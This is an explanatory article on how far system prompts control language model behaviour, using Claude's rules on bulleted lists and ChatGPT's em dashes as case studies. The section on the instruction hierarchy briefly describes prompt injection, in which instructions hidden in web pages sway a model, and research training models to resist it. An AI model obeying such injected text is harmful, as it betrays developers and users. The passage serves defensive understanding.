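# The limits of system prompts in controlling how language models write and behave

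## How a system prompt works and what it competes with

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these programs further to behave as assistants that answer questions, write code and hold conversations. A company that builds a product on such an assistant usually tells it how to behave through a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model's maker or a developer places before the conversation. The instructions may set a role, a tone, an output format or subjects to avoid. Writing a system prompt takes no special skill and changing it takes minutes, while retraining a model takes money, data and a lot of time, so companies exercise much of their control over AI products by writing instructions in ordinary prose.

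A system prompt only partly controls how a model writes and behaves. Training gives the model habits that carry into every conversation, such as answering in bulleted lists or repeating certain words. An instruction against a habit may remove it or only make it less frequent. The instruction and the habit both affect the probability of the next piece of text, so their effects can be compared.

### Who writes the prompt

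Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), who collected system prompts from two public libraries of custom assistants, describe a rough consensus that system prompts are for instructions that apply throughout the conversation and take precedence over conflicting instructions in later messages. In one of their examples, the prompt sets up an assistant that writes sales emails, requires a neutral tone and one recipient at a time, and tells the assistant not to engage with other topics. A test user then asked for an email to Tim Cook of Apple about cancelling a subscription. Two models with the same instructions but different training responded differently. OpenAI's GPT-4o declined and offered help with sales emails, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, wrote the email.

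Several parties can add text to the input of an OpenAI model. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that describes how the company intends its models to behave, uses "system message" only for text that OpenAI itself adds (OpenAI, 2025). A customer who builds an application on the model writes a "developer message", and the person typing writes user messages. Most other companies also call the developer's text a system prompt, and that broader usage is more convenient. ChatGPT users can also save custom instructions, which are preferences that the product adds to the model's input in every conversation. Developers may not know that there is a system message, and users typically see neither that message nor the developer's. Someone puzzled by an odd answer often can't tell which of these texts caused it, or whether any of them did.

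### From messages to probabilities

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, so a fixed pattern called a chat template converts the list of messages in a conversation into one sequence. The template places the system prompt first, followed by the user's message, with markers to open and close each turn. It then adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model writes its reply from there. On later turns, the template lays out the whole conversation again with the system prompt still at the top, so the distance between the system prompt and the new reply grows as the conversation goes on.

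For each position in the answer the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, write this as

z = f(s, u, x)

where s is the system prompt, u the user's message, x the answer so far and f the model with its weights, the billions of numbers that training has set. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

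p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to x and runs the model again, until the model produces a marker that ends the turn.

The system prompt is an input to this calculation and doesn't change the model's weights. Its contribution is the difference between two sets of logits, which Dong and colleagues compute directly. They run the same model twice on the same conversation, once with the custom prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant", and subtract one set of logits from the other.

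Under this formula, a system prompt instruction such as "Never use the word X" can make a token very improbable but cannot bring its probability to zero, because the exponential of any finite number is greater than zero. A developer who needs a guarantee has to change the logits directly or check and correct the finished text.

Companies adjust a model's style by changing either its system prompt or the model itself. In January 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality more conversational through a change that its *Model Release Notes* call a "Personality System Prompt Update". Nineteen days later, it gave the same model a more measured tone in both ChatGPT and the API, which developers use to access the model from their own software. ChatGPT's system prompt would not normally apply to API use, so the second update was presumably a change to the model.

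### Where trained defaults come from

A trained default is what a model tends to do when its input contains no instructions to do otherwise. Defaults build up over several stages of training.

In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict text. It receives passages from an enormous collection and assigns probabilities to each possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. The model learns grammar and facts this way, along with which phrases tend to follow others and which punctuation goes with which kind of writing. It is not yet an assistant. It may well follow a question with five more, because lists of questions are common on the web.

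Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning. The model learns to imitate example answers formatted with the chat template, and this training gives the system, user and assistant markers their meaning. The objective is still prediction, so the model copies the style of the examples as well as their content. If most of them open by restating the question, the model will tend to do so too.

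The next step is to train a second model, the reward model, on judgements of which of two answers is better. In the standard formulation, the reward model gives each answer a score r, and the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))). Training fits the scores to the recorded judgements. Judges do not report why they preferred an answer, so the reward model learns to give higher scores for any feature that tends to occur in preferred answers, whether accuracy or a tidy layout. Reward models have learned to favour lists in this way.

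In reinforcement learning, the assistant produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the answers that score well become more likely. Developers commonly add a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. In the textbook version, the exact solution is to multiply the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescale, where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty. As an invented example, suppose a habit adds 0.3 to the score of an otherwise equal answer, and β is 0.1. The odds of the habit then rise by a factor of exp(3), or about 20, so a habit that appeared in half of all answers now appears in about 95 per cent. Real training only approximates this solution, but the calculation gives one reason why a mild preference among judges can become a near-universal habit of style, which is called a tic when it recurs where it does not fit.

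Reinforcement learning sometimes teaches the same behaviour that written instructions ask for. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) cites a rule that advised earlier models to show their working before answering a hard calculation. Newer models learn to do this through reinforcement learning, so the advice has become largely unnecessary. Conflict arises when a prompt calls for something that training has discouraged. Dong and colleagues describe post-training as installing "strong priors" in favour of an articulate, knowledgeable and accommodating assistant, and they conclude from earlier work on personas and simulation that in a conflict "the prior often wins".

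### The instruction hierarchy

The chat template produces one sequence of tokens, so the system text has no built-in authority over the rest. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., 2024) compares this to an operating system that runs every program in kernel mode, with full access to everything. A sentence in a web page could influence a model reading it as much as a sentence from the developer. Attackers exploit this by hiding instructions in such material, a technique known as prompt injection. The paper proposes that models learn to defer to the more privileged instruction when two conflict.

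Their method is now dated, but it set the pattern for later work. They generated artificial conversations with conflicts between three levels of privilege, and used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train GPT-3.5 to resolve the conflicts in favour of the higher level. This summary comes from *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a follow-up that uses five levels and gives more weight during training to violations near the top of the hierarchy. According to the paper, no earlier published training method went beyond three or four levels.

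The comparison with operating systems is imperfect. A processor enforces kernel mode in its circuits, so an ordinary program cannot override it. Mu and colleagues point out that models instead learn to give system messages precedence, which leaves that precedence open to accidental errors as well as manipulation. How reliably a model follows its system prompt therefore varies with how well its training covered the case at hand. Mu and colleagues also found that a model able to follow a constraint in the user's message does not always follow the same kind of constraint in the system message, so following the system prompt seems to be a partly separate skill.

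OpenAI's Model Spec contains the most detailed public version of a hierarchy. Since September 2025 it has had five levels of authority:

- Root: rules in the Spec that no message can override, mostly prohibitions against serious harm.
- System: rules that OpenAI sets in the Spec or sends in a system message.
- Developer: instructions from the builder of the application.
- User: instructions from the person in the conversation.
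- Guideline: defaults that give way even to an implicit signal. A user who wants the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly set aside the guideline against swearing.

Quoted text, tool outputs and the model's own earlier answers have no authority by default. The model should gather every instruction that might apply to the request, drop any that conflict with a higher-level instruction, have been replaced by a later message at the same level, or look like mistakes, and follow the rest.

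OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company argues that more capable models have to understand intentions and values because their instructions will not cover every situation. The new edition therefore groups its guidance under five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged, with guidelines still weak defaults. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, likewise reports that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change.

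When OpenAI revised its Model Spec, it retired most of its detailed style guidance and now wants style to adapt to what people prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A new section covers what the model may infer from memories and past conversations. Inferred preferences never outrank an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level, according to the German trade article *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (KIberblick, 2026). If a developer's prompt requires plain paragraphs, the model should write them even when a user's past chats suggest they prefer tables.

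Stylistic habits can be among the hardest to change, even though the Spec's hierarchy places tone and formatting at or near the bottom, where a developer's explicit instruction overrides them. The hierarchy only ranks instructions against each other. A tic is an unwritten habit with no level of authority, and it acts through the model's weights whether or not any document mentions it. The model also has no separate procedure for checking which instruction outranks which before it produces the next token.

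In its March 2026 account, OpenAI gives several reasons why its models don't always behave as the Model Spec describes. Training may lag behind changes to the Spec, and it can never cover every situation. It can also teach unwanted behaviour by accident, or produce the right answers for the wrong reasons, so that the model behaves differently when the situation changes. Accidental teaching is the obvious explanation for most tics.

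### A worked example

The effect of a prompt that discourages a habit is easiest to calculate in log-odds. A habit with probability p has odds of p / (1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of those odds. If an instruction lowers one token's logit by 4 and leaves all other logits unchanged, that token's log-odds fall by exactly 4, which divides its odds by about 55.

The following numbers are invented to illustrate how the same instruction, with a strength of 4, affects habits of different initial strengths.

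| Probability before | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −2.2 | −6.2 | 0.002 |
| 0.50 | 0.0 | −4.0 | 0.02 |
| 0.90 | 2.2 | −1.8 | 0.14 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.6 | 0.64 |

This instruction is equally strong in both cases, but a developer would conclude that it works almost perfectly on the habit at 0.50 and fails on the habit at 0.99, which still appears in most answers. A developer therefore learns little about an instruction's strength from its compliance rate, the share of answers in which the model obeys it, without also knowing how often the habit appeared without the instruction.

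The model behind the table is too simple in several respects. Probably the most important is that it treats the push from an instruction as constant. The push depends on the user's message, the wording of the instruction and how often training included anything like it, so the same sentence might have a push of 6 in one conversation and 1 in another. An instruction could even push in the wrong direction, because telling a model not to use a word also places that word in the input, which could in principle make it more likely.

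A habit such as a flattering tone or a tendency to use lists usually spreads over many tokens and can take many forms. Probabilities must add up to one, so when an instruction makes one form less likely, other wordings become more likely, and some of them may be similar to it. The model's input also includes the answer so far, so a first bullet point makes a second more likely. Occurrences of a habit therefore tend to cluster, and one early slip can set the format for the rest of the answer.

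An instruction's effect also depends on how the software picks tokens. If there are only two candidates and the software always takes the more probable one, a habit with probability 0.14 never appears and one with probability 0.64 always does, so a gradual shift in probability shows up as all or nothing. Many current models also write hidden reasoning before they answer. An instruction can work through that reasoning, for instance when the model restates it and checks a draft against it, and a single shift in the logits describes this process poorly.

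### Three demands on a prompt

Developers tend to speak of a prompt as working or not working, but they may have any of three different things in mind.

The most modest demand on a system prompt is to change how often something happens. A developer who finds the answers too heavily formatted may be content if the number of lists drops by half. Prompts suit this demand well because they shift probabilities, and to test the effect, the developer need only count the lists with and without the instruction. Counting is easy when the behaviour is clearly defined. Mu and colleagues study only instructions that can be objectively judged as pass or fail, such as a requirement to respond only in English, which rules out a requirement to be humorous.

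Preventing something altogether is much harder. The instruction in the table reduced one habit from 0.50 to about 0.02. If these are probabilities for each place where the habit could occur, and the places are independent, an answer with forty such places still has about a 52 per cent chance of containing the habit at least once. To bring that chance below 1 per cent, the instruction would have to lower the log-odds by about 8.3 instead of 4, or by about 10.5 for a habit that started at 0.90. Even a lapse that occurs in only one answer out of ten thousand, which is unlikely to appear in a test of a hundred answers, would occur about a hundred times a day in a product that gives a million answers a day.

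The remaining demand is to change one behaviour without altering anything else. The system prompt is part of the input for every token of every answer, even answers in which the unwanted behaviour would never have appeared, so an instruction about one behaviour can shift the probabilities of all the others. A prompt that requires short answers might remove unwanted lists but also a warning about mixing two medicines. A developer who counted only lists would record a success. To detect the loss, the developer has to measure qualities the instruction doesn't cover, such as accuracy or the willingness to answer legitimate questions, and decide in advance which of them to check.

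## Bulleted lists in Claude's answers

Anthropic's assistant Claude tends to break its answers into headings, bold phrases and bulleted lists, though some recent models do so less than older ones. Since 2024, Anthropic has used the system prompt of its own chat product to discourage this. It publishes the main part of that prompt for each model, so outsiders can see how the rules on lists have changed, including more than once in 2026.

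### Why assistants answer in lists

Many assistants habitually use bulleted lists, partly because reward models often give answers higher scores for formatting. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in models that are now out of date, and traced it from the judges' preferences to the finished assistant.

The study began with four collections of preference data, each containing pairs of answers to the same question, marked with the one a judge preferred. One collection held about 50,000 judgements by users of Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models. GPT-4 had judged the pairs in two others, and the fourth, with 700,000 pairs, used several kinds of judge. In every collection, the preferred answers were longer on average. In Chatbot Arena, preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. In AlpacaEval, a benchmark judged by GPT-4,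 the averages were 325 and 239. People and GPT-4 also tended to prefer answers with lists and bold text, and GPT-4's preference was typically stronger.

Averages like these can't show whether judges prefer lists or prefer good answers that happen to contain lists. Zhang and colleagues built pairs of answers that were identical except for one feature. For lists, they took 200 answers that contained one, removed the list formatting, and had seven models judge the two versions. A judge indifferent to format would prefer the list about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo preferred it in 76 per cent of pairs, and preferred bold text in 89.5 per cent. The other six judges were smaller open models, whose preferences ranged from 50 to 93.5 per cent for lists and from 37.5 to 99.25 per cent for bold text. The paired test did not cover length, so the word counts are the only evidence on length.

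One of the six was a version of another that its developers had retrained to remove several known biases, though not those about formatting. After retraining, its preference for bold text fell from 95.5 to 77.5 per cent, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5 to 84 per cent.

Very little data is enough to create such a preference. Zhang and colleagues deleted every answer with the relevant formatting from a training set and trained a reward model on the rest. They then retrained it after adding small batches of pairs in which the preferred answer had the formatting and the rejected one did not.

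| Biased pairs added | Preference for lists | Preference for bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The base set had 71,600 pairs, so the smallest batch was about a hundred pairs. That batch raised the preference for lists by 20 points, and one ten times as large raised it by only another 8. The two responses in each added pair differed only in format. In ordinary preference data, they would also differ in content, which would blur the signal, so the same effect would presumably take more pairs.

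Assistants that Zhang and colleagues trained with these reward models used more lists and bold text than before, even when the reward model came from the cleaned data. The effect was stronger when the assistant kept producing new answers for scoring during training than when it learned from a fixed set. Their explanation is that adding formatting is easier than improving the content, so it raises the score faster. The percentages measure how often a reward model scores the list higher, but not by how much, so they can't be used in the reinforcement learning formula to predict how common lists will become.

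Developers can also reduce the preference in training. Deleting all the formatted pairs removed 57 per cent of the data and produced a worse reward model. Splitting the reward model's score into a quality part and a format part, and using only the quality part, worked better. This cut the preference for lists from 92.5 to about 54 per cent, with no loss of accuracy on a separate benchmark.

None of the seven judges came from Anthropic, so these results make it likely, but do not prove, that Claude's lists have a similar origin. In a shared chat transcript, *LLM-shaped evolution of prose* (2026), Claude wrote that despite instructions to minimise formatting "my default pull is toward structure", and attributed this to heavily formatted web pages in its training data. This is weak evidence, because a model has no record of its training or count of its own lists, and the mention of instructions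 suggests that Claude was partly paraphrasing its system prompt.

### The published rules

Anthropic is the only major AI company that publishes the system prompts for its chat products, according to the software developer Simon Willison in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026). Willison has turned Anthropic's archive of these prompts, which goes back to July 2024, into files that he can compare version by version. The prompts apply to the claude.ai website and the Claude mobile apps, but not to the API, where developers write their own (Anthropic, *System prompts*).

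Haiku is the smallest and fastest Claude model, and Sonnet and Opus are larger. A more capable tier above Opus has existed since June 2026, and its public version is Fable.

In an older copy of Anthropic's *System prompts* archive, from late 2025, the earliest strict rule against lists is in the prompt for Haiku 3.5, a 2024 model. Anthropic told the model that its prose should "never include bullets or numbered lists anywhere" unless the user explicitly asked for a list. Instead, the model was to write the items in a sentence, following the pattern "some things include: x, y, and z". The same prompt specifies how many spaces to put before a nested bullet, presumably for the lists that users did ask for.

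In the autumn 2025 prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Anthropic banned lists in casual or emotional conversation and in reports, documents and explanations. The sentence that forbids lists "for reports, documents, explanations, or unless the user explicitly asks" seems to have lost some words in editing, so it is unclear whether the ban extends to everything else.

The rule for Fable 5 appears in Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), the Russian version of a documentation page that reproduces the prompts in English. It allows a list if the user asks for one or if the content is so multifaceted that lists are "essential for clarity". For reports, documentation and explanations, it keeps the older ban in nearly the same words. The two rules conflict when a user asks for an explanation of a multifaceted subject, and the prompt has no rule for choosing between them.

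Six weeks later, the prompt for a different model did not include the ban. A single sentence in Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) permits lists when the user asks for them or when the content is multifaceted enough that they "help with clarity". Fable 5.1 received the same sentence on 1 September, in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026). That prompt adds that Claude should always comply when a user asks for plain text, and that it should leave out formatting in friendly, personal or emotional chats because formatting makes a conversation feel more formal.

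| Model | Date of prompt | When Claude may use a list |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 3.5 | 2024 model | Only when the user explicitly asks |
| Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | Autumn 2025 | On request; otherwise not in casual conversation, reports, documents or explanations |
| Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | On request, or when "essential for clarity"; in reports, documents and explanations only on request |
| Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | On request, or when lists "help with clarity" |
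| Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | As for Opus 5, but not in personal chats or when declining a task |

Willison's spring 2026 comparison of Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7 covers only highlights and includes no change to the rules on lists. For the models after Fable 5.1, the best guide is Anthropic's advice to developers. Its *Prompting best practices* lists formatting and writing density among the ways Fable 5.1 differs from Fable 5. It lists neither in the corresponding entries for Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, which suggests that Anthropic saw no large new shift in format.

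### "Genuinely" and "honestly"

In the prompts for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic also tells Claude to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Its reason is that Claude is honest by default, so adding such words to persuade people will "come off as disingenuous".

When Fable 5.1 appeared, Drew Breunig, who writes about AI systems, called the rule a "hot fix" in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (2026). He suggested that the overuse of "honestly" had been hard to remove in training, or that someone had reported it too late. He was comparing Fable 5.1 only with Fable 5, whose prompt has no such rule, but the rule is older than both. Willison's comparison shows that the Opus 4.6 prompt included it without explanation in February 2026, and that Anthropic dropped it for Opus 4.7 in April. Willison presumed that the new model no longer had the habit.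 An earlier form of the rule, in the Haiku 3.5 prompt, forbade Claude to begin with remarks about its own honesty or directness.

Anthropic banned the words, lifted the ban and brought it back within six months. The simplest explanation is that the tic faded in one model and returned in another, which could happen if each round of post-training uses different data and reward models. Anthropic may also have decided in April that the rule was no longer worth its space, then changed its mind by July. Only a count of the words in each model's answers, with and without the rule, would show which explanation is right.

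Anthropic used the word "genuinely" in its own Fable 5.1 prompt. In a passage on users who have had bad experiences with mental-health care, it tells Claude to acknowledge them "proportionately and genuinely". Experiments on prohibitions can test whether naming a forbidden thing makes a model more likely to produce it.

### What a published rule is evidence of

A rule on one of these pages proves that Anthropic gave a model that instruction from a certain date in certain products. It is also fair evidence that someone at the company had seen or expected the behaviour it forbids. It does not show how often the behaviour occurred without the rule or how often it still occurs with it, so readers cannot tell from the page whether the rule works.

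A rule may also be added for reasons outside the model. The Fable 5.1 prompt has a long new section against reproducing song lyrics. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) suggests that the reason is a lawsuit by music publishers, which had been in the news only days before. If so, the new section is better evidence of Anthropic's legal position than of any change in how often Claude quotes songs.

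Deletions are harder to interpret than additions. When a rule disappears from the published prompt, the habit it targeted may have gone, but the rule may equally have done harm, or Anthropic may have moved it to an unpublished part of the prompt. The prompt does have unpublished parts. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations, which the published prompt no longer mentions, Claude described detailed rules for using it and attributed them to extra blocks that the product adds when particular features are on. Claude could have invented this, but leaked copies of the prompts support its description. The copies Breunig compared include rules on web search, while Anthropic's published page for Fable 5 has none.

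Willison also tested whether the published prompt affects what Claude writes. Anthropic had included an example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and Claude recognises the character as Sonic, declines to draw him and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison typed in the parent's request, Fable 5.1 replied in almost the same words and drew the axolotl. This single trial, on a request that matched the example exactly, shows how closely a model can follow its prompt when the prompt supplies the answer. It doesn't show how well a general rule about lists works against a habit that could appear in any answer.

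In the same prompt, Anthropic tells Claude never to use bullet points when declining a task, because taking more care over the wording softens the refusal. But one of the prompt's examples shows Claude declining to draw a picture-book cover and giving the alternatives as a numbered list. Although a numbered list is not strictly a set of bullet points, a model could well learn from the example that lists are acceptable in refusals.

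### Did the ban on lists make the prose worse?

Breunig's main complaint was that Fable 5 and Opus 5 "write in bulleted lists while actively avoiding bullets", packing curt points into dense paragraphs. He thought this was "partially due to" a system prompt that discouraged bullets without explaining why. If so, the prompt reduced the number of bullets but contributed to worse prose, which counting bullets would not reveal.

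The mechanism is plausible because a rule that makes bullets less likely makes other forms more likely. If a model has learned to organise an explanation as eight separate points, the nearest alternative to eight bullets is eight clipped sentences in a row. To write linked prose, the model would have to plan the answer differently, making some points subordinate to others and leaving some out. The wording of the Fable 5 rule may have worsened the problem, because it includes a pattern for listing items inside a sentence, and following that pattern produces a list without bullets.

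But this explanation does not fit the dates for Opus 5, whose 24 July prompt already had the relaxed rule permitting lists wherever they help. Breunig may have used the model through the API or in another product, but then the claude.ai prompt would not have applied. His copy of the prompts was leaked, but its wording on lists matches Anthropic's pages, so an inaccurate copy does not explain the discrepancy. He compared the two Fable prompts and seems to have extended the conclusion to Opus 5 without checking its prompt.

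The history of the rule weakens the explanation for Fable 5 too. Anthropic had been telling Claude to write its lists into sentences since Haiku 3.5, in almost identical words, but Breunig's complaint is about models from 2026. If the rule causes compressed prose, something that changed in the models must also contribute. Breunig suspects that newer models follow instructions more literally, though he suggests this to explain why they gave poor results with older sets of instructions. A model that only partly followed the ban would have kept using bullets, while one that followed it more closely would have had to put the same points into sentences.

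Fable 5 can also write dense prose without the claude.ai prompt. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a guide for API developers, warns that after long stretches of work with tools the model can produce "dense arrow-chain shorthand" and refer to reasoning that the user never saw. This differs from an ordinary chat, and it probably happens because working notes carry over into the final message.

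Fable 5.1 provides a rough natural experiment, because Anthropic relaxed the rule in the chat product when it released the model. If the strict rule had been the main cause, the prose should have become less dense. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1* instead describes prose that is sometimes denser than Fable 5's, with longer sentences and fewer paragraph breaks. Anthropic wrote this for API developers, who use the model without the claude.ai prompt, so density appears to be at least partly a trained default. However, the description gives no figures, and Breunig disliked curt sentences, which are a different fault from long ones.

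Other instructions could also have contributed. The Opus 5 prompt includes an instruction to keep answers "focused, brief, and concise", and a separate line at the end repeats the request for reasonable concision. A model can shorten an answer by covering fewer points or by squeezing the same points into fewer words. Anthropic evidently knows that models may squeeze, because its guide to Fable 5 recommends an instruction to keep answers short by selecting what to include, not by compressing the writing into fragments. The Fable 5 chat prompt had no general demand for brevity, so brevity instructions could explain Opus 5's behavior better than Fable 5's.

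On this evidence, the ban on lists may have contributed to Fable 5's style but probably had little to do with Opus 5's. Anyone with API access could test this more directly, because the API leaves out the claude.ai prompt and Anthropic publishes the text. They could put the same few hundred questions to Fable 5 with the full published prompt and with the same prompt minus the strict list rule, then have judges rate the answers for readability without knowing which prompt was used. Running both versions on Fable 5.1 as well would separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the model. Breunig's article makes no such comparison, and he presents his view as an impression.

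### Anthropic's advice on format

Anthropic's current advice to developers differs from the way it wrote its own strict rule. Its best practices guide recommends telling Claude what to do instead of what to avoid. For example, it suggests asking for "smoothly flowing prose paragraphs" instead of writing "Do not use markdown in your response". Markdown is the simple notation that chat products turn into bullets and bold type. A ban makes one outcome less likely but leaves the rest to the model's defaults, while describing the desired prose makes the model more likely to produce it.

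The guide also recommends giving a reason for a rule. For example, Anthropic considers a ban on ellipses more effective when the prompt explains that software will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce them. A model that has the reason can apply it to cases the rule didn't name, and could infer, for instance, that a table would be just as awkward to read aloud. The reason in the Fable 5.1 prompt for avoiding formatting in personal chats could work the same way.

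Another suggestion is to write the prompt in the style the answers should have. Anthropic says that removing markdown from a prompt can reduce the amount in the output. This is expected, since a language model works by continuing text. A prompt that bans bullets in a bulleted list of rules therefore discourages them through its instructions but encourages them through its formatting.

*Write better with Claude Fable 5.1*, a tutorial from the training site DAIR.AI Academy, describes an Anthropic instruction for density. The instruction defines "mannered prose" as the use of metaphor and flourish in place of direct statement, gives examples such as "a dial worth turning" for a parameter worth varying, and explains why the style irritates readers. The tutorial contrasts this with "Be concise", which sets a goal without identifying which phrases to cut.

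Anthropic publishes this advice without the measurements behind it. It also asks developers to test any technique it describes for one model before using it with another.

### One rule on successive models

A sample block that Anthropic offers to developers who want fewer lists shows most clearly why such tests are needed. Its instructions are to write reports and other long texts in "clear, flowing prose" and to use lists only for truly discrete items or at the user's request. The block doesn't follow Anthropic's advice very closely, since its firmest sentences are prohibitions in capital letters. Beneath it, Anthropic now warns that Fable 5.1 already formats less than earlier models, so a block like this "can suppress structure the content needs". Anthropic advises developers using that model to remove the block or replace it with a shorter rule.

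The log-odds calculation from the previous section shows how a useful rule can become harmful even if its wording stays the same. Suppose, using invented figures, that the rule always lowers the log-odds of a list by 4 and that the newer model starts with a weaker habit of writing lists.

| Model and request | Chance of a list without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, ten-step instructions | 0.99 | 0.64 |
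| Older model, short explanation | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Newer model, ten-step instructions | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Newer model, short explanation | 0.30 | 0.01 |

On the older model, the rule does roughly what its author wanted. It removes most lists from short explanations and leaves most of them in instructions, where readers need to find a particular step. On the newer model, short explanations have almost no lists to remove, and the rule removes most of the useful lists from instructions. The calculation ignores the block's exception for discrete items, which should protect some of those lists. It also assumes that the rule affects both models equally. If the newer model follows instructions more closely, it will lose even more useful lists.

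Anthropic gives the same warning about instructions more generally. In its guide to Fable 5, it says that skills (saved instructions for particular tasks) written for earlier models are often too prescriptive and can lower the quality of the output. Breunig cites a reviewer who got terrible results using an old slide-making skill with Fable, and much better ones after deleting a good part of it. Anthropic has also shortened its own prompts, cutting the one for its coding tool Claude Code by 80 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*.

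A developer who moves to a new model therefore has to measure the default again before deciding whether to keep a formatting rule. The test questions need to include some that should be answered with a list.

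## The em dash in ChatGPT and other models

Writers use the em dash, a long dash, to set off an aside or mark a break in a sentence. It is a good test of whether a model follows written instructions because a program can count it and a comma, full stop or pair of brackets can nearly always replace it. Avoiding em dashes only requires different punctuation, whereas avoiding bullets may require reorganising a whole explanation. ChatGPT nevertheless kept using em dashes after users told it to stop.

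### The complaints and the November 2025 fix

By late 2024, recruiters and people posting on LinkedIn were beginning to treat the em dash as a sign of machine writing, according to *Who will speak for the em dash?* (Crick, 2026). In March 2025, a commenter objected to the "ChatGPT hyphen" in a fashion brand's advertising copy. A podcast clip repeated the phrase, and it caught on. People who drafted emails or essays with ChatGPT now had a reason to remove the dashes.

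Many users found that they couldn't stop ChatGPT from using em dashes. In *Please make it stop using em dashes!*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user said they had reminded ChatGPT to leave them out, only to find them "back in abundance" two drafts later. In another thread, *ChatGPT's failure to follow persistent instruction relating to long em dashes*, a user complained that ChatGPT had repeatedly confirmed the preference and then ignored it in the same conversation. Someone else selected a sentence with an em dash, asked ChatGPT to replace the dash, and received a sentence that still had one.

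Forum members shared workarounds, including a prompt that told ChatGPT it was a student whose professor would give a zero for a single em dash. The member who wrote a shorter version counted five and eight em dashes in two essays written without it and none in two written with it. But the first two essays came from GPT-4o and the others from Monday, a different ChatGPT persona, so the difference may be due to the persona rather than the prompt. Another user posted ChatGPT's explanation, which itself contained em dashes. It attributed the habit to style guides and described it as "hardcoded into the marrow" of ChatGPT's training, but it is no better as evidence than Claude's account of its lists.

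In November 2025, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would now follow custom instructions not to use em dashes. He called this a "small-but-happy win". ChatGPT had previously ignored such instructions, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen*. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* pointed out that OpenAI had not changed the default, so users without such an instruction would still get em dashes.

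Gizmodo also found users replying to Altman with examples of ChatGPT breaking the rule. These replies show that lapses continued but not how often, because people for whom the instruction worked had little reason to post. Altman gave no compliance rate. OpenAI also had ChatGPT write a public apology for "ruining the em dash", and the apology contained one. This is weak evidence that the fix failed, because a text about em dashes has an obvious reason to include one, and OpenAI may not have told ChatGPT to avoid them.

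OpenAI may have offered a setting instead of changing the default because its users disagreed about em dashes. According to 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash*, Altman told the podcaster Theo Von that the company had added em dashes because users liked them, and that "now I think we have too many".

### Freeburg's counts

Freeburg's *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on how far an instruction reduces em dashes. Freeburg, an independent researcher, asked twelve models from five companies for 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics. Each model wrote one set of essays with no style instructions and another with instructions to use flowing prose paragraphs without markdown, headers, bullet points, bold text or lists. Each set came to about 10,000 words per model, except for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which covered only three topics because of a usage limit.

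| Model | Em dashes per 1,000 words, no instruction | Told to avoid markdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.29 | 1.31 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7.51 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 4.16 | 4.23 |
| GPT-4o | 4.12 | 2.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.28 | 1.48 |
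| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The instruction removed all markdown from eleven models and most of it from Haiku 3.5. It did not mention em dashes, and its effect on them ranged from none to complete removal. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 98 per cent of its em dashes, while GPT-4.1 dropped only 14 per cent.

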